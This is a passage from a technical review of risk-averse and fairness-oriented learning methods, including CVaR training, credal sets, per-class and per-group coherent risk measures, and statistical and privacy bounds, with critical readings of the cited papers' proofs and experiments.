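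If the probabilities are for someone else to use, the change that CVaR training makes to them is therefore a defect. The user's losses depend on the treatment chosen, but CVaR training guards against large log losses instead. It seems better to train with a proper loss and then apply the risk measure to the losses from each possible action.

### Guarding against plausible distributions

Löhr and colleagues also apply the risk measure after training, but they point out that the best decision depends on the true probabilities, above all those of rare outcomes, which are the hardest to estimate. If the estimated probability of a dangerous outcome is zero, no reweighting of the estimated distribution can make it positive. They therefore replace the single estimate with a credal set, which contains every distribution reasonably compatible with the evidence.

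Their method, CreWare, starts from a trained network and compares each new case with the training cases, using the network's internal features. Similar training cases count as evidence. Let $\hat p$ be the class frequencies among them, weighted by similarity, and let $N$ be the total weight. The credal set is built from the distributions $p$ that satisfy

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, p) \le \frac{\log(1/c)}{N},$$

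where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $c$ is a plausibility level between 0 and 1. The set is large for a case unlike anything in the training data and shrinks as evidence accumulates.

The final report minimises the highest expected excess of the loss over the threshold across the credal set. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with the excess in place of the loss. At a threshold of 0.5, a single estimate of 0.8 gives a report of 0.61, while a range of plausible values from 0.55 to 0.9 gives a report of 0.55.

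Löhr and colleagues first tested the method on tissue images corrupted to different degrees. At tail fractions of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2, the method's CVaR was at least as low as that of networks trained directly on CVaR, and its advantage grew with the corruption. Its mean loss was slightly higher on clean images and lower on badly corrupted ones. The differences were smaller under the Brier score, which penalizes confident errors less because it cannot exceed 2.

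In a simulated triage problem, patients are healthy, have flu or have sepsis, and a classifier decides whether to send them home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. The loss is 20 for sending a septic patient home, at most 2 for the right care, and 6 to 8 for treating a healthy patient. The training data contain only about six septic patients with atypical features, but such patients are much more common in the test data.

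CreWare lowered the CVaR from 10.2 to 6.7 and raised the mean cost from 1.63 to 1.97, compared with a network that minimises expected cost. Admitting everyone to intensive care would give a CVaR of 8. Applying the same decision rule to the network's single estimate also reduced the tail cost, but the mean cost was roughly three times as high because nearly everyone went to intensive care.

With 30 atypical septic patients in the training data instead of six, most of the advantage disappeared. The ordinary network's CVaR fell to 7.4, CreWare's was 6.49, and credal sets from a group of ten networks did slightly better, at 6.36. Training directly on CVaR prevented the catastrophic decisions whenever the data included some of these patients but failed when there were none.

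The last experiment was a driving task in which a short route crosses three hazardous squares, each with a 10 per cent chance of a crash. The short route has a higher expected reward than a safe detour, 20.4 against 14, but a 27 per cent chance of a crash. A planner that applied CVaR to the observed crash frequencies took the short route as long as it had recorded no crashes. The credal planner always took the detour. With $c = 0.15$, a crash probability of 0.21 is still plausible after eight safe crossings of a square, and 0.09 is still plausible after 20. The hazard was real in this task, so the caution was useful. If the squares had been harmless, the credal planner would still have taken the detour at first and lost reward without avoiding any crashes.

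## A separate risk measure for each class or group, from 2018

A single risk measure treats a missed tumour and a false alarm alike if their losses are equal. A hospital may want to guard against the worst missed tumours but only keep the average loss from false alarms small. In *Risk-Averse Classification*, Vitt and colleagues therefore give each class its own coherent risk measure, for example the mean for healthy patients and CVaR for ill ones.

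### Errors and risks by class

The error of a case in this framework is the distance from the classifier's output to the region where that output should lie. Let $\varphi(x;\pi)$ be the output of a classifier with parameters $\pi$, and let $K_i$ be the correct region for class $i$. The errors in that class are

$$Z^i(\pi) = \mathrm{dist}\big(\varphi(X^i;\pi),\,K_i\big),$$

where $X^i$ is a random case from the class. For a linear classifier with a weight vector of length one, the two regions are the scores above and below zero. The error is then the margin error with zero in place of every negative value. Unlike the ν-support vector machine, this measure gives no credit for being far on the correct side.

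With $k$ classes, the classifier can output $k-1$ scores, one for each plane that separates a class from the rest. A case lies in the region for class $i$ if its $i$-th score is non-negative and its other scores are negative, and in the region for the last class if all its scores are negative. A new case with two positive scores lies in no region, so the classifier assigns it to the nearest region.

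Each choice of $\pi$ gives a list of class risks, $\rho_1(Z^1), \dots, \rho_k(Z^k)$. A classifier is Pareto-optimal if no other classifier lowers the risk of one class without raising the risk of another.

Finance has a similar problem called risk sharing. A firm splits a total loss among its units, each with its own risk measure, and looks for the split with the lowest total risk. It can divide a loss of 10 into 5 and 5 or into 9 and 1. In classification, the only way to shift errors between classes is to change the classifier, and this can produce few of the conceivable splits. The best shares in finance also rise and fall together, but there is no reason to expect this of errors in different classes. Vitt and colleagues therefore needed new proofs for their results.

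Their main condition is that $\varphi$ is an affine function of the parameters (linear plus a constant) and that the regions and the set of allowed parameters are convex. Each class risk is then a convex function of $\pi$, by the same two inequalities that make training with a single coherent measure convex. It follows that every Pareto-optimal classifier solves

$$\min_\pi\; \sum_{i=1}^k w_i\,\rho_i\big(Z^i(\pi)\big)$$

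for some non-negative weights $w_i$ that sum to one. Vitt and colleagues also state the converse, but that requires every weight to be positive. If a class has weight zero, a solution can be needlessly bad for it. Positive homogeneity gives the weights a simple meaning, since $w_i\rho_i(Z^i) = \rho_i(w_iZ^i)$. Changing a class's weight is the same as changing the unit in which one measures its errors.

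A further theorem says that the solution also minimises an ordinary weighted average of the errors,

$$\sum_{i=1}^k\sum_{j=1}^{m_i}\mu^i_j\,\mathrm{dist}\big(\varphi(x^i_j;\pi),K_i\big), \qquad \mu^i_j = w_i\,q^i_j,$$

where $m_i$ is the number of cases in class $i$ and $q^i$ is a list of worst-case weights from the dual representation of $\rho_i$. The published proof takes any worst-case list at the solution, which isn't enough. Suppose a class has two cases with errors $1+\pi$ and $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ lies between −1 and 1, and the measure is the maximum. The best $\pi$ is 0, where both errors are 1 and every list of weights is a worst case. But if all the weight is on the first case, the weighted error is lowest at $\pi=-1$. Only equal weights make 0 a solution. The theorem is still true, because a minimax argument shows that a suitable list exists.

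The formula for $\mu^i_j$ separates two effects of the method. The class as a whole receives weight $w_i$, and within the class the risk measure moves weight towards the larger errors. Training on a class-weighted average produces the first effect without risk measures.

### A support vector version

For the linear classifier, the convex theory allows a useless solution. If $v=0$ and $\gamma=0$, every score is zero, which is on the boundary of both regions, so every error is zero. Requiring $\|v\|=1$ excludes this solution but makes the problem non-convex. In their experiments, Vitt and colleagues instead used a soft margin, which separates the regions so that one contains scores of at least 1 and the other scores of at most −1. The distance to the correct region is then the hinge loss, and the set of parameters is convex again.

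One of their versions applies the mean-upper-semideviation to class 0 and a mixture of mean and CVaR to class 1:

$$\begin{aligned}
\min\;\; & \frac{\lambda}{m_0}\sum_{j}(z^0_j+u^0_j) + (1-\lambda)\left[\frac{\beta}{m_1}\sum_j z^1_j + (1-\beta)\Big(t+\frac{1}{\alpha m_1}\sum_j u^1_j\Big)\right] + \delta\|v\|^2\\
\text{subject to}\;\; & v^\top x^0_j-\gamma \ge 1-z^0_j, \qquad v^\top x^1_j-\gamma\le -1+z^1_j,\\
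& u^0_j \ge z^0_j-\frac{1}{m_0}\sum_l z^0_l, \qquad u^1_j\ge z^1_j-t, \qquad z^0_j,z^1_j,u^0_j,u^1_j\ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The $z$ variables are the hinge losses, and the $u$ variables are the excesses over the class mean in class 0 and over $t$ in class 1. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the classes. All the constraints are linear, so the problem is hardly more difficult to solve than that of the usual soft-margin machine.

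### Cost weighting in another form

Under the zero-one loss, a separate CVaR for each class adds little to the class weights. If $e_i$ is the error rate within class $i$, the CVaR of that class is the smaller of 1 and $e_i/\alpha_i$. As long as no error rate exceeds its tail fraction, the objective is

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha_i}(\ell^i_{0/1}) = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\alpha_i}\,e_i,$$

where $\ell^i_{0/1}$ is the zero-one loss in class $i$. This is cost-weighted classification, in which an error in class $i$ has a fixed price. With equal class weights, $\alpha=0.5$ for healthy patients and $\alpha=0.1$ for ill ones, a percentage point of error among the ill costs five times as much as one among the healthy. The designer could have written down the prices directly.

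Once a class's error rate exceeds its tail fraction, the objective differs from cost weighting in a harmful way. Suppose $\alpha=0.1$ in both classes, the weights are equal, and a classifier has an error rate of 12 per cent in each class. Both CVaRs are 1, so the objective is 1. A classifier that labels everyone healthy has a CVaR of 0 for healthy people and 1 for ill patients, so its objective is only 0.5. The CVaR for ill patients was already at its maximum, so misclassifying all of them does not increase it.

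With the hinge loss, CVaR can also shift weight within a class, but only if more than a fraction α of the class has a positive loss. Otherwise CVaR equals the mean loss of the class divided by α, and it again acts as a class weight.

### Three data sets

Vitt and colleagues tested five combinations of risk measures on public data from the UCI repository. The task was to recognise malignant breast tumours, diabetes, or hazardous tremors in a coal mine. They compared the results with those of a classifier that minimises the average hinge loss of each class with equal weight, and one that applies a single mixture of mean and CVaR to all cases. A third benchmark, based on the Huber loss, gave the same results as the average hinge loss. All figures come from cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest.

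Their main metric was the F1 score, $2T/(2T+E)$, where $T$ is the number of class 1 cases the classifier finds and $E$ is its total number of errors. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a random case of class 1 ranks above a random case of class 0, so it does not depend on the threshold. The table compares the benchmarks with the combination given above, at the settings with the highest F1.

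| Data (class 0 + class 1) | Objective | Errors, class 0 | Errors, class 1 | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (357 + 212) | average | 21 | 15 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
| | single CVaR mixture | 17 | 11 | 0.935 | 0.984 |
| | separate measures | 11 | 9 | 0.953 | 0.985 |
| Diabetes (500 + 268) | average | 107 | 80 | 0.668 | 0.830 |
| | single CVaR mixture | 92 | 93 | 0.654 | 0.832 |
| | separate measures | 125 | 62 | 0.688 | 0.830 |
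| Tremors (2,414 + 170) | average | 471 | 64 | 0.284 | 0.762 |
| | single CVaR mixture | 203 | 93 | 0.342 | 0.755 |
| | separate measures | 230 | 87 | 0.344 | 0.755 |

The paper's text gives the best F1 for diabetes as 0.686, but its table lists that score for a different combination. Vitt and colleagues conclude that their approach does better on F1 for all three data sets. Elsewhere they describe the gains as small but significant, though they report no statistical test.

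The comparison is flawed because the new models have a tuned parameter, $\lambda$, and neither benchmark does. On the diabetes data, the models trained with the average and with the separate measures both make 187 errors. The model with separate measures misses 18 fewer people with diabetes but raises 18 more false alarms, and its F1 is better only because F1 rewards finding cases of class 1. The AUC is the same to three decimals. A different class weight, or just a different threshold, could produce the same shift in errors.

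The average size of the errors is one sign that more than the threshold changed. It fell from 0.184 to 0.123 in class 1 but rose only from 0.164 to 0.169 in class 0. A threshold shift large enough to cause that fall would, by itself, have raised the class 0 figure by at least 0.04. The plane must therefore have changed direction, unless the weight vector became shorter, which would shrink every distance. A class-weighted average could also have turned the plane.

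Class balance also seems to explain the gain on the tremor data, where the AUC fell. The same combination of measures, tuned for AUC instead, used $\lambda=0.47$ and raised 817 false alarms. At $\lambda=0.59$ it raised 230, though α also changed, from 0.58 to 0.84. The single CVaR mixture nearly matches the separate measures without any $\lambda$, but it too changes the class balance, because its CVaR pools all cases and 93 per cent of them belong to class 0. If the mixture is half mean and half CVaR at $\alpha=0.6$, a tremor in the tail has about 6 times the weight of an uneventful case in the tail, compared with 14 times under the average. None of these classifiers is much use, since always predicting no tremor makes only 170 errors.

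The breast cancer result is harder to dismiss. Errors fell in both classes, from 36 to 20 in total, and the AUC rose, so a shift in the threshold cannot fully explain the improvement. If the two classifiers misclassified entirely different tumours, a split at least as uneven as 36 to 20 would occur by chance about 5% of the time, and less often if their errors overlapped. But this calculation ignores tuning. Vitt and colleagues apparently chose the parameters using the same cross-validated score they report, and the new models had more parameters to tune.

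Even here, it isn't clear that aversion to large errors made the difference. The chosen tail fraction was 0.75, so CVaR could raise a malignant tumour's weight by at most a third. If fewer than 75 per cent of the malignant tumours had a positive hinge loss in training, which is likely on data this easy to separate, the CVaR term only gave the whole class more weight. Using a mixture of mean and CVaR for both classes gave 21 errors instead of 20, which is weak support for the paper's remark that using the same type of measure twice does not work as well.

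One of the new models may be the missing benchmark. It is supposed to combine the mean for class 0 with the mean-upper-semideviation for class 1, but the printed problem measures excesses over a number $t$ that the optimizer can raise without increasing the objective. A large enough $t$ makes every excess zero, which leaves a class-weighted average hinge loss. If the experiments used the problem as printed, class weighting alone achieved an F1 of 0.937 on breast cancer, 0.685 on diabetes and 0.331 on tremors, and accounts for a little over half of the gain on breast cancer and most of it on the other two data sets.

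The tables of risks on the test data do not help to decide this, because they contain almost no information about the tail. At most about 55 per cent of any class is on the wrong side of the plane, so CVaR at the reported levels of $\alpha$ (0.75, 0.85 and 0.95) is just the mean divided by $\alpha$. The mean-upper-semideviation is nearly as redundant. If all the positive errors exceed the class mean, it equals the mean times $2-e$, where $e$ is the error rate. For the benign tumours under the average objective, this factor is 1.94, and the table implies 1.95. The tables would have needed a CVaR at an $\alpha$ of 0.03 or less to show whether the worst errors on the benign tumours shrank.

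### Fairness between groups

The same construction works if the parts of the population are social groups instead of classes. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, split the expected loss into one expected loss for each group and combine these with an aggregator that measures their mean and their deviation. They wrote down axioms for the aggregator and found that they lead to the risk measures of mathematical finance. One of the training objectives they propose is CVaR over groups. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the population and has average loss $R_g$, this is

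$$\min_t\left\{t+\frac1\alpha\sum_g p_g\,(R_g-t)_+\right\},$$

the average loss in the worst-off groups that together make up a share α of the population.

CVaR over groups, like the category-based DRO of Hu and colleagues, can rank classifiers differently from ERM even under the zero-one loss. The uneven classifier from that comparison has error rates of 5 per cent for nine tenths of the patients and 45 per cent for the rest. At $\alpha=0.2$, its CVaR over groups is 25 per cent, against 10 per cent for the even classifier.

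The coherence axioms take on a new meaning when the losses are group averages.

| Axiom | Meaning for groups |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A model that is no worse for any group cannot get a worse score. |
| Translation | An equal rise in every group's loss raises the score by that amount and leaves the measured unfairness unchanged. |
| Positive homogeneity | The unit of loss does not affect the ranking of models. |
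| Subadditivity | A model's bad results for one group can offset another model's bad results for a different group. |

Monotonicity is the most important property here, because it ensures that raising one group's loss never lowers the measured risk. An objective that only penalised the gap between two groups with losses of 1 and 3 would be minimised if the first group's loss rose to 3. For groups of equal size, the mean-upper-semideviation with $\kappa=1$ rises from 2.5 to 3 under this change, so it does not reward harming the better-off group. Some popular fairness criteria do allow such harm. Equal opportunity requires that the true positive rate, the share of truly positive cases that the classifier labels positive, be the same in every group. Wang, Nguyen and Hanasusanto (2021), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification with Fairness Constraints*, note that a classifier that labels everyone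 positive satisfies this perfectly.

Translation equivariance is more open to dispute. It makes error rates of 1 and 5 per cent as unequal as rates of 41 and 45 per cent, although someone who compares ratios would find the first pair far more unequal. If the aggregator is also law-invariant, it treats two groups of the same size as interchangeable, which does not suit a designer who wants to protect one group in particular because of past discrimination.

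A more basic objection is that group averages hide differences in the kinds of error. Two groups can have the same average loss even if all the errors in one are missed illnesses and all those in the other are false alarms. The result also depends on how the groups are chosen. Suppose a classifier makes no errors on white women and black men but errs on 20 per cent of black women and white men, and all four groups are equally large. The error rate is then 10 per cent for each sex and for each race, so an aggregator over either attribute does not detect the disparity. Michael Kearns and co-workers described this problem in 2018 and called it "fairness gerrymandering".

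Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, judge a classifier by social welfare instead, using welfare functions from economics. They justify this with a thought experiment associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing who they will be in it. Someone in that position has reason to care about the distribution of outcomes but not about who receives which outcome, so the thought experiment supports law invariance across individuals. It gives less support to comparing groups, since that person could turn out to be any member of a group, including the worst-treated.

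### Many classes at once

A designer with ten classes needs ten weights, which are hard to choose. Dentcheva and Tian (2025), in *Robust and Fair Multi-Class Classification via Systemic Risk*, replace the weighted sum with a second coherent measure applied to the class risks. They build on axioms that Aray Almen and Dentcheva proposed in 2024 for systemic risk, the risk of a system with several parts. These axioms resemble the usual four, except that the measure applies to a list of losses and the translation axiom adds the same amount to every loss in the list.

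If class $i$ has risk $R_i$ and share $c_i$, and $\bar R$ is the weighted average of the class risks, the mean-upper-semideviation gives

$$\rho_{\text{sys}} = \bar R + \kappa\sum_i c_i\,(R_i-\bar R)_+ .$$

Suppose there are three classes with equal shares. One classifier has risks of 1, 1 and 4, and another has a risk of 2.2 in every class. The first has the lower average risk, 2, but with $\kappa=1$ it scores 2.67 and the second scores 2.2. In the dual representation, the maximization raises the weight of the first classifier's third class from 1/3 to 5/9. The designer sets only $\kappa$, and the weights adjust to whichever classes are difficult.

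*Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* (2025) proves that such a combined measure is convex if the inner measures are convex and the outer one is convex and monotone. It also says that the penalty keeps the parts "functioning at a similar level of risk". That is too strong, because the penalty only discourages inequality, and risks of 1, 1 and 4 still rank better than a risk of 3 in every class.

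Dentcheva and Tian apply the idea to a standard multi-class support vector machine developed by Koby Crammer and Yoram Singer. The machine computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The loss for a case is the amount by which the true class's score falls short of the highest other score plus 1, or zero if it doesn't fall short.

In each round of training, Dentcheva and Tian compute the class risks at the current parameters and approximate each from below by a plane that touches it there. They then solve a small master problem to find better parameters, using all the planes collected so far and a penalty for moving too far. For $N$ classes and $n$ features, the master problem has $1+N(n+2)$ variables, regardless of the number of cases. They prove that the method converges. They also state that the computation grows in proportion to the number of cases, but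 their proof of this covers only the work in one round and does not limit the number of rounds.

### Noisy digits

They tested the method on images of handwritten digits. In one experiment, they moved 10 per cent of the training images in each of three classes to a wrong class. They used the mean-upper-semideviation within each class and combined the classes by a plain average. With $\kappa=0.05$, the mean test loss was 15 to 18 per cent lower in each class than with the ordinary machine, although the training loss was slightly higher. With all ten digits, few images and 90 per cent of the pixels missing, the test losses fell by 36 to 42 per cent.

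These are large effects for such a small $\kappa$, which changes no case's weight by more than 5 per cent. Raising $\kappa$ further brought little or no gain, and with ten classes it made the test loss steadily worse. The effects may instead come from the regularisation. The ordinary machine adds up the average losses of the classes, whereas the risk-averse one takes their mean, and both add $\sigma$ times the squared length of the weight vectors. If $\sigma$ was the same, this penalty was in effect three times as strong for the risk-averse machine with three classes and ten times as strong with ten. A stronger penalty typically raises the training loss and lowers the test loss on noisy data, and here the advantage would grow with the number of classes, as it did. But this would not explain why the two machines did not differ significantly with mislabelled images and $\kappa=0.01$, where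 the penalties would have been just as unequal.

Dentcheva and Tian also compared ways of combining the classes, again with mislabelled images. The second coherent measure gave an average F1 of 0.730, against 0.698 for the best of four versions with a plain average, and it scored higher in all 30 runs. But they set $\kappa$ to 0.05 in the outer measure, so it could not change any class's weight by more than 5 per cent. That alone seems unlikely to produce such a consistent gain.

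### Groups within classes

For fairness, they divide each class by a sensitive attribute such as sex and add another level of aggregation. If a class contains two groups with shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ and risks $V_1$ and $V_2$, the risk of the class is

$$p_1V_1+p_2V_2+\kappa\,p_1p_2\,|V_1-V_2| .$$

They tested this on a survey of drug use with 1,885 participants, predicting whether someone had used a drug in the past year. They recorded the wrong sex in 20 per cent of the training and tuning data. The fairness score is the smaller true positive rate divided by the larger, so 1 is best. The rival method from Wang and colleagues limits the gap between the true positive rates under the worst distribution near the observed one.

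| Method | F1 | Ratio of true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine | 0.815 | 0.788 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.793 | 0.869 |
| Dentcheva and Tian | 0.810 | 0.896 |

Both fair methods clearly improve the ratio. The difference of 0.027 between them is less certain, since each ratio varied by about 0.06 across the 20 runs. Dentcheva and Tian acknowledge that the two ranges overlap and base their argument on the combination of fairness and F1.

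Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, extend the method to more groups, including combinations of sex and race. They penalise differences between cases within a group, between groups within a class, and between classes. The table gives averages over 100 runs. The income data are from the Adult data set, where the task is to predict who earns over 50,000 dollars a year. The insurance data concern public health coverage, and the authors train on data from California and test on data from eight states.

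| Data and groups | Ratio, ordinary machine | Ratio, new method | F1, ordinary machine | F1, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 2 sexes | 0.833 | 0.953 | 0.781 | 0.787 |
| Income, 3 races | 0.743 | 0.876 | 0.781 | 0.789 |
| Insurance, 2 sexes | 0.951 | 0.967 | 0.670 | 0.668 |
| Insurance, 5 races | 0.747 | 0.819 | 0.670 | 0.669 |
| Insurance, 10 combinations | 0.565 | 0.665 | 0.670 | 0.669 |

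On the income data, raising the penalty between groups from zero to its maximum, with the other settings fixed, increased the ratio for the sexes from about 0.85 to 0.95 with almost no loss in F1. An older method that limits the covariance between sex and the classifier's score did equally well for the sexes but slightly worse for the races.

The penalty between groups made almost no difference to the insurance results, so they need a different explanation. The improvement came from the penalty between classes, which contains no information about sex or race. F1 rose in five states but fell in Florida, Georgia and Texas, where public coverage is less common. The largest fall was 3.65 percentage points, in Texas. The pooled figures don't show this split between states. It would be expected if the new method simply labels more people as covered, which helps where coverage is common and causes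 false positives where it is rare.

Labelling more people as covered would also improve the ratio without treating any group differently. If two groups have true positive rates of 0.50 and 0.45, the ratio is 0.90. Raising both rates by 0.20 leaves the gap unchanged but increases the ratio to 0.93. With ten groups, some of them small, much of the measured gap is sampling noise, and noise of a given size lowers the ratio less when the rates are higher. A test for equal true positive rates at the 5 per cent level rejected equality in only 8.0 per cent of the trials for the ordinary machine and 6.4 per cent for the new method, so there was little detectable unfairness to remove.

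Dentcheva and Tian also address the complaint that equal group averages can conceal unequal treatment within a group. They use an inequality index that gives a person a benefit of 0 for a missed positive, 1 for a correct label and 2 for a false positive. On the insurance data, the new method lowered inequality within groups by about 10 per cent, while the other fair methods left it almost unchanged. But this index, too, falls when a classifier replaces missed positives with false positives. For example, if a classifier mislabels 25 per cent of a group, the index is 0.157 when missed positives make up 20 per cent of the group and false positives 5 per cent, but 0.112 when the shares are 10 and 15 per cent.

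## Data requirements and outliers, 2014–2026

With 10,000 cases and a tail fraction of 0.01, about 100 cases determine an estimate of CVaR. Suppose the losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, for which the true CVaR is 5.61. The average of the 10,000 losses has a standard error of 0.01, but their empirical CVaR has a standard error of 0.14. Reducing the second figure to 0.01 would take about two million cases. (The spread of 100 tail losses accounts for an error of only 0.10. The rest arises because the number of losses beyond the true VaR also varies from sample to sample.)

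*The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* calls $n\alpha$ the effective tail sample size and uses a construction to show that no method can avoid this reduction in sample size. The construction starts with any ordinary learning problem with non-negative losses and adds blank cases, on which every model has zero loss, until the real cases make up only a share α of the population. Each model's CVaR is then its mean loss over the whole population divided by α, which equals its mean loss on the real cases. Minimising CVaR with $n$ cases therefore means solving the original problem with only about $n\alpha$ informative ones.

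### Guarantees for bounded losses

Suppose the losses lie between 0 and 1 and there are $M$ candidate models. The model with the lowest empirical CVaR then has a true CVaR that exceeds the best available, on average, by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2M)}{n\alpha}} .$$

For ERM the same formula holds with $\alpha=1$. The blank cases show that the rate is tight, so only the constant can improve.

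Most classifiers have continuous parameters instead of a finite list of settings. Soma and Yoshida (2020), in *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk*, study gradient steps on Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula that use each case once and update the threshold along with the parameters. They assume convex losses between 0 and 1 with slopes of at most $G$, and a convex set of parameters with diameter $D$. For small α, the expected excess CVaR is at most

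$$\frac{\sqrt{(D^2+1)\,(G^2+(1-\alpha)^2)}}{\alpha\sqrt n}.$$

With $G=D=1$, 10,000 cases and $\alpha=0.01$, this bound equals 1.99, which guarantees nothing for a loss that cannot exceed 1. Lowering it to 0.1 takes about four million cases. The best known lower bound for problems of this kind is of order $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, ten times smaller here than the rate $1/(\alpha\sqrt n)$, so nobody has shown the rate to be tight. It is probably pessimistic, because the proof allows every step to be as steep as the steepest, but near the solution only about one case in a hundred produces a steep step.

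Soma and Yoshida's guarantees also cover repeated passes over the data if the losses are smooth, but they are weaker by a constant factor below 3. For smooth non-convex losses, their bound on the generalisation error shrinks only as $n^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times as much data.

Lee, Park and Shin (2020), in *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, study all measures of the form $\min_t\{t+E[v(L-t)]\}$, including CVaR and the entropic measure. Their bound depends on the Rademacher average, which measures how well the losses of the available models can match random plus and minus signs. The proof is a contraction argument. Such arguments multiply this average by the steepest slope of $v$, which is $1/\alpha$ for CVaR. A second theorem bounds the expected loss of a model trained on one of these measures. If some available model has almost no loss, the choice of measure hardly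 affects this bound, which is consistent with the earlier finding about networks that fit every training case.

A small CVaR is easier to certify than a large one. Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, start from prior weights on the classifiers and measure complexity by how far training moves these weights. For a learner that picks one of $M$ equally weighted classifiers, with empirical CVaR $\hat C$, the true CVaR exceeds $\hat C$ by at most

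$$\sqrt{\frac{5.4\,\hat C K}{\alpha n}}+2\varepsilon_n\hat C+\frac{5.4K}{\alpha n},$$

where $K$ is $\log M$ plus a term for the required confidence, and $\varepsilon_n$ is of order $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ up to logarithms. Take 22,000 classifiers, a million cases, $\alpha=0.01$ and 90 per cent confidence. If $\hat C$ is 0.5, the bound on the gap is 0.093. If $\hat C$ is zero, it is 0.009.

The theorem is also stated for classifiers that choose at random among several models, but the printed version cannot be right in that case. It bounds the average of the models' separate CVaRs by the CVaR of their averaged losses plus terms that vanish as $n$ grows. The earlier mixture of five classifiers is a counterexample, because each classifier has a CVaR of 1, yet with enough data the theorem would bound their average CVaR by a number close to 0.2. This problem does not arise when the learner chooses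 a single model.

For spectral measures, Justin Khim and co-authors proved in 2020 that the empirical risks approach the true ones for all models in a class at once. Holland and Haress (2021) point out in *Spectral risk-based learning using unbounded losses* that this result requires bounded losses and gives no guarantee for any particular learning algorithm. Mehta and colleagues assume only slightly more than a finite variance, but they consider one fixed model. They bound the root mean squared error of its estimated spectral risk by a multiple of $\phi_{\max}/\sqrt n$, where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest weight relative to equal weighting. For the exponential losses above, their bound is at best 8.7, while the actual error is 0.14. The bound is still useful for choosing a measure, because $\phi_{\max}$ is 100 for CVaR at $\alpha=0.01$ but only 2 for the extremile, so a measure with mild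 weights needs little extra data.

### Losses without a bound

Hinge and log loss have no upper limit, and a few enormous losses can dominate a tail average. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* assumes only that $E[L^{1+\lambda}]\le M$ for some λ between 0 and 1. When λ is below 1, the variance may be infinite. The best possible excess CVaR is then of order

$$\frac{M^{1/(1+\lambda)}}{\alpha}\left(\frac1n\right)^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)},$$

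apart from a factor for the complexity of the model class. Halving the error takes four times as much data at $\lambda=1$, eight times at $\lambda=0.5$ and 32 times at $\lambda=0.25$. For time series whose dependence fades quickly, the cost is a further logarithmic factor.

An example shows why no method can improve on this rate. Suppose a loss of 100 occurs with probability 1 in 10,000, and all other losses are zero. Then $E[L^2]=1$, and the CVaR at $\alpha=0.01$ is also 1. But 37 per cent of samples of 10,000 cases contain no such loss, so they are indistinguishable from samples from a population with a CVaR of zero.

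The paper also states that the plain empirical CVaR attains this rate with high confidence, which is false. The proof relies on an inequality for sample means, and the appendix asserts the last step of that inequality without deriving it. Suppose a loss of 29,000 occurs with probability 1 in 5 million and the loss is otherwise zero. The assumption then holds with $\lambda=0.5$ and $M=1$. With 10,000 cases and $\alpha=0.01$, the true CVaR is 0.58. According to the theorem, the empirical CVaR exceeds the true one by more than about 18 in at most 0.1 per cent of samples. But 0.2 per cent of samples contain the large loss, and their empirical CVaR is at least 290. For a single model, the rate does hold for the average error. Holland and Tanabe describe the same failure for sample means in general. When the variance is finite, the sample mean has the best possible mean squared error, but its high-confidence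 bounds are exponentially worse than those of more robust estimators.

One remedy is to cap each loss at $(Mn)^{1/(1+\lambda)}$. In the example the cap is 464, so the freak loss adds at most 4.6 to the empirical CVaR instead of 290. The cap rises with $n$, so its effect fades as data accumulate, but the user has to know or guess $M$ and λ. Another remedy, the median of means, divides the data into blocks, computes an estimate in each and takes the median. A few bad cases can spoil only a few blocks. Combined with a cap, this method tolerates a share ε of corrupted cases with an additional error of order $(M\epsilon)^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}/\alpha$. But it requires searching a grid of models, which is not feasible with many parameters.

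Holland and Haress use a different method for spectral measures when losses have finite variance. At each step, their algorithm draws a fresh batch to estimate the distribution of losses, shifts the parameters slightly in a random direction, and computes the weighted loss of one new case at the shifted parameters. It then moves the parameters in the opposite direction by an amount proportional to that weighted loss, so it needs no derivatives. They run the procedure several times on separate parts of the data and choose among the results by estimating the risk of each on held-out cases, with an estimator that limits the influence of extreme losses.

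The guarantee is weak because an error of ε takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-8}$ cases, so halving the error takes 256 times as much data. The paper attributes this mainly to the cases used to estimate the distribution at each step. The theorem also requires weights that change gradually with rank, which excludes CVaR, though gradient methods for CVaR already need only on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ cases. The version used in the experiments, which adds gradient information for speed, had lower misclassification rates than ERM on several benchmark data sets.

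The 2026 paper on robustness also concludes that CVaR decisions can be unstable in a way that ERM's are not, but its example shows a problem with heavy tails that CVaR does not make worse. The paper constructs two models and a heavy-tailed population in which changing one case reverses the choice between the models, with a probability that falls only polynomially in $n$. The losses in this example change with the sample size, and for both models they are positive on less than a share α of the cases. CVaR is therefore the mean loss divided by α, and the choice under ERM reverses in exactly the same cases.

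### The price of privacy

An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. Designers usually achieve this by adding random noise scaled to the largest effect one record can have. For losses between 0 and $B$, one record can change the mean by up to $B/n$ but the empirical CVaR by up to $B/(n\alpha)$.

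*The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* proves that the best private estimate of CVaR has an error of order

$$B\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\alpha}}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon n\alpha}\right).$$

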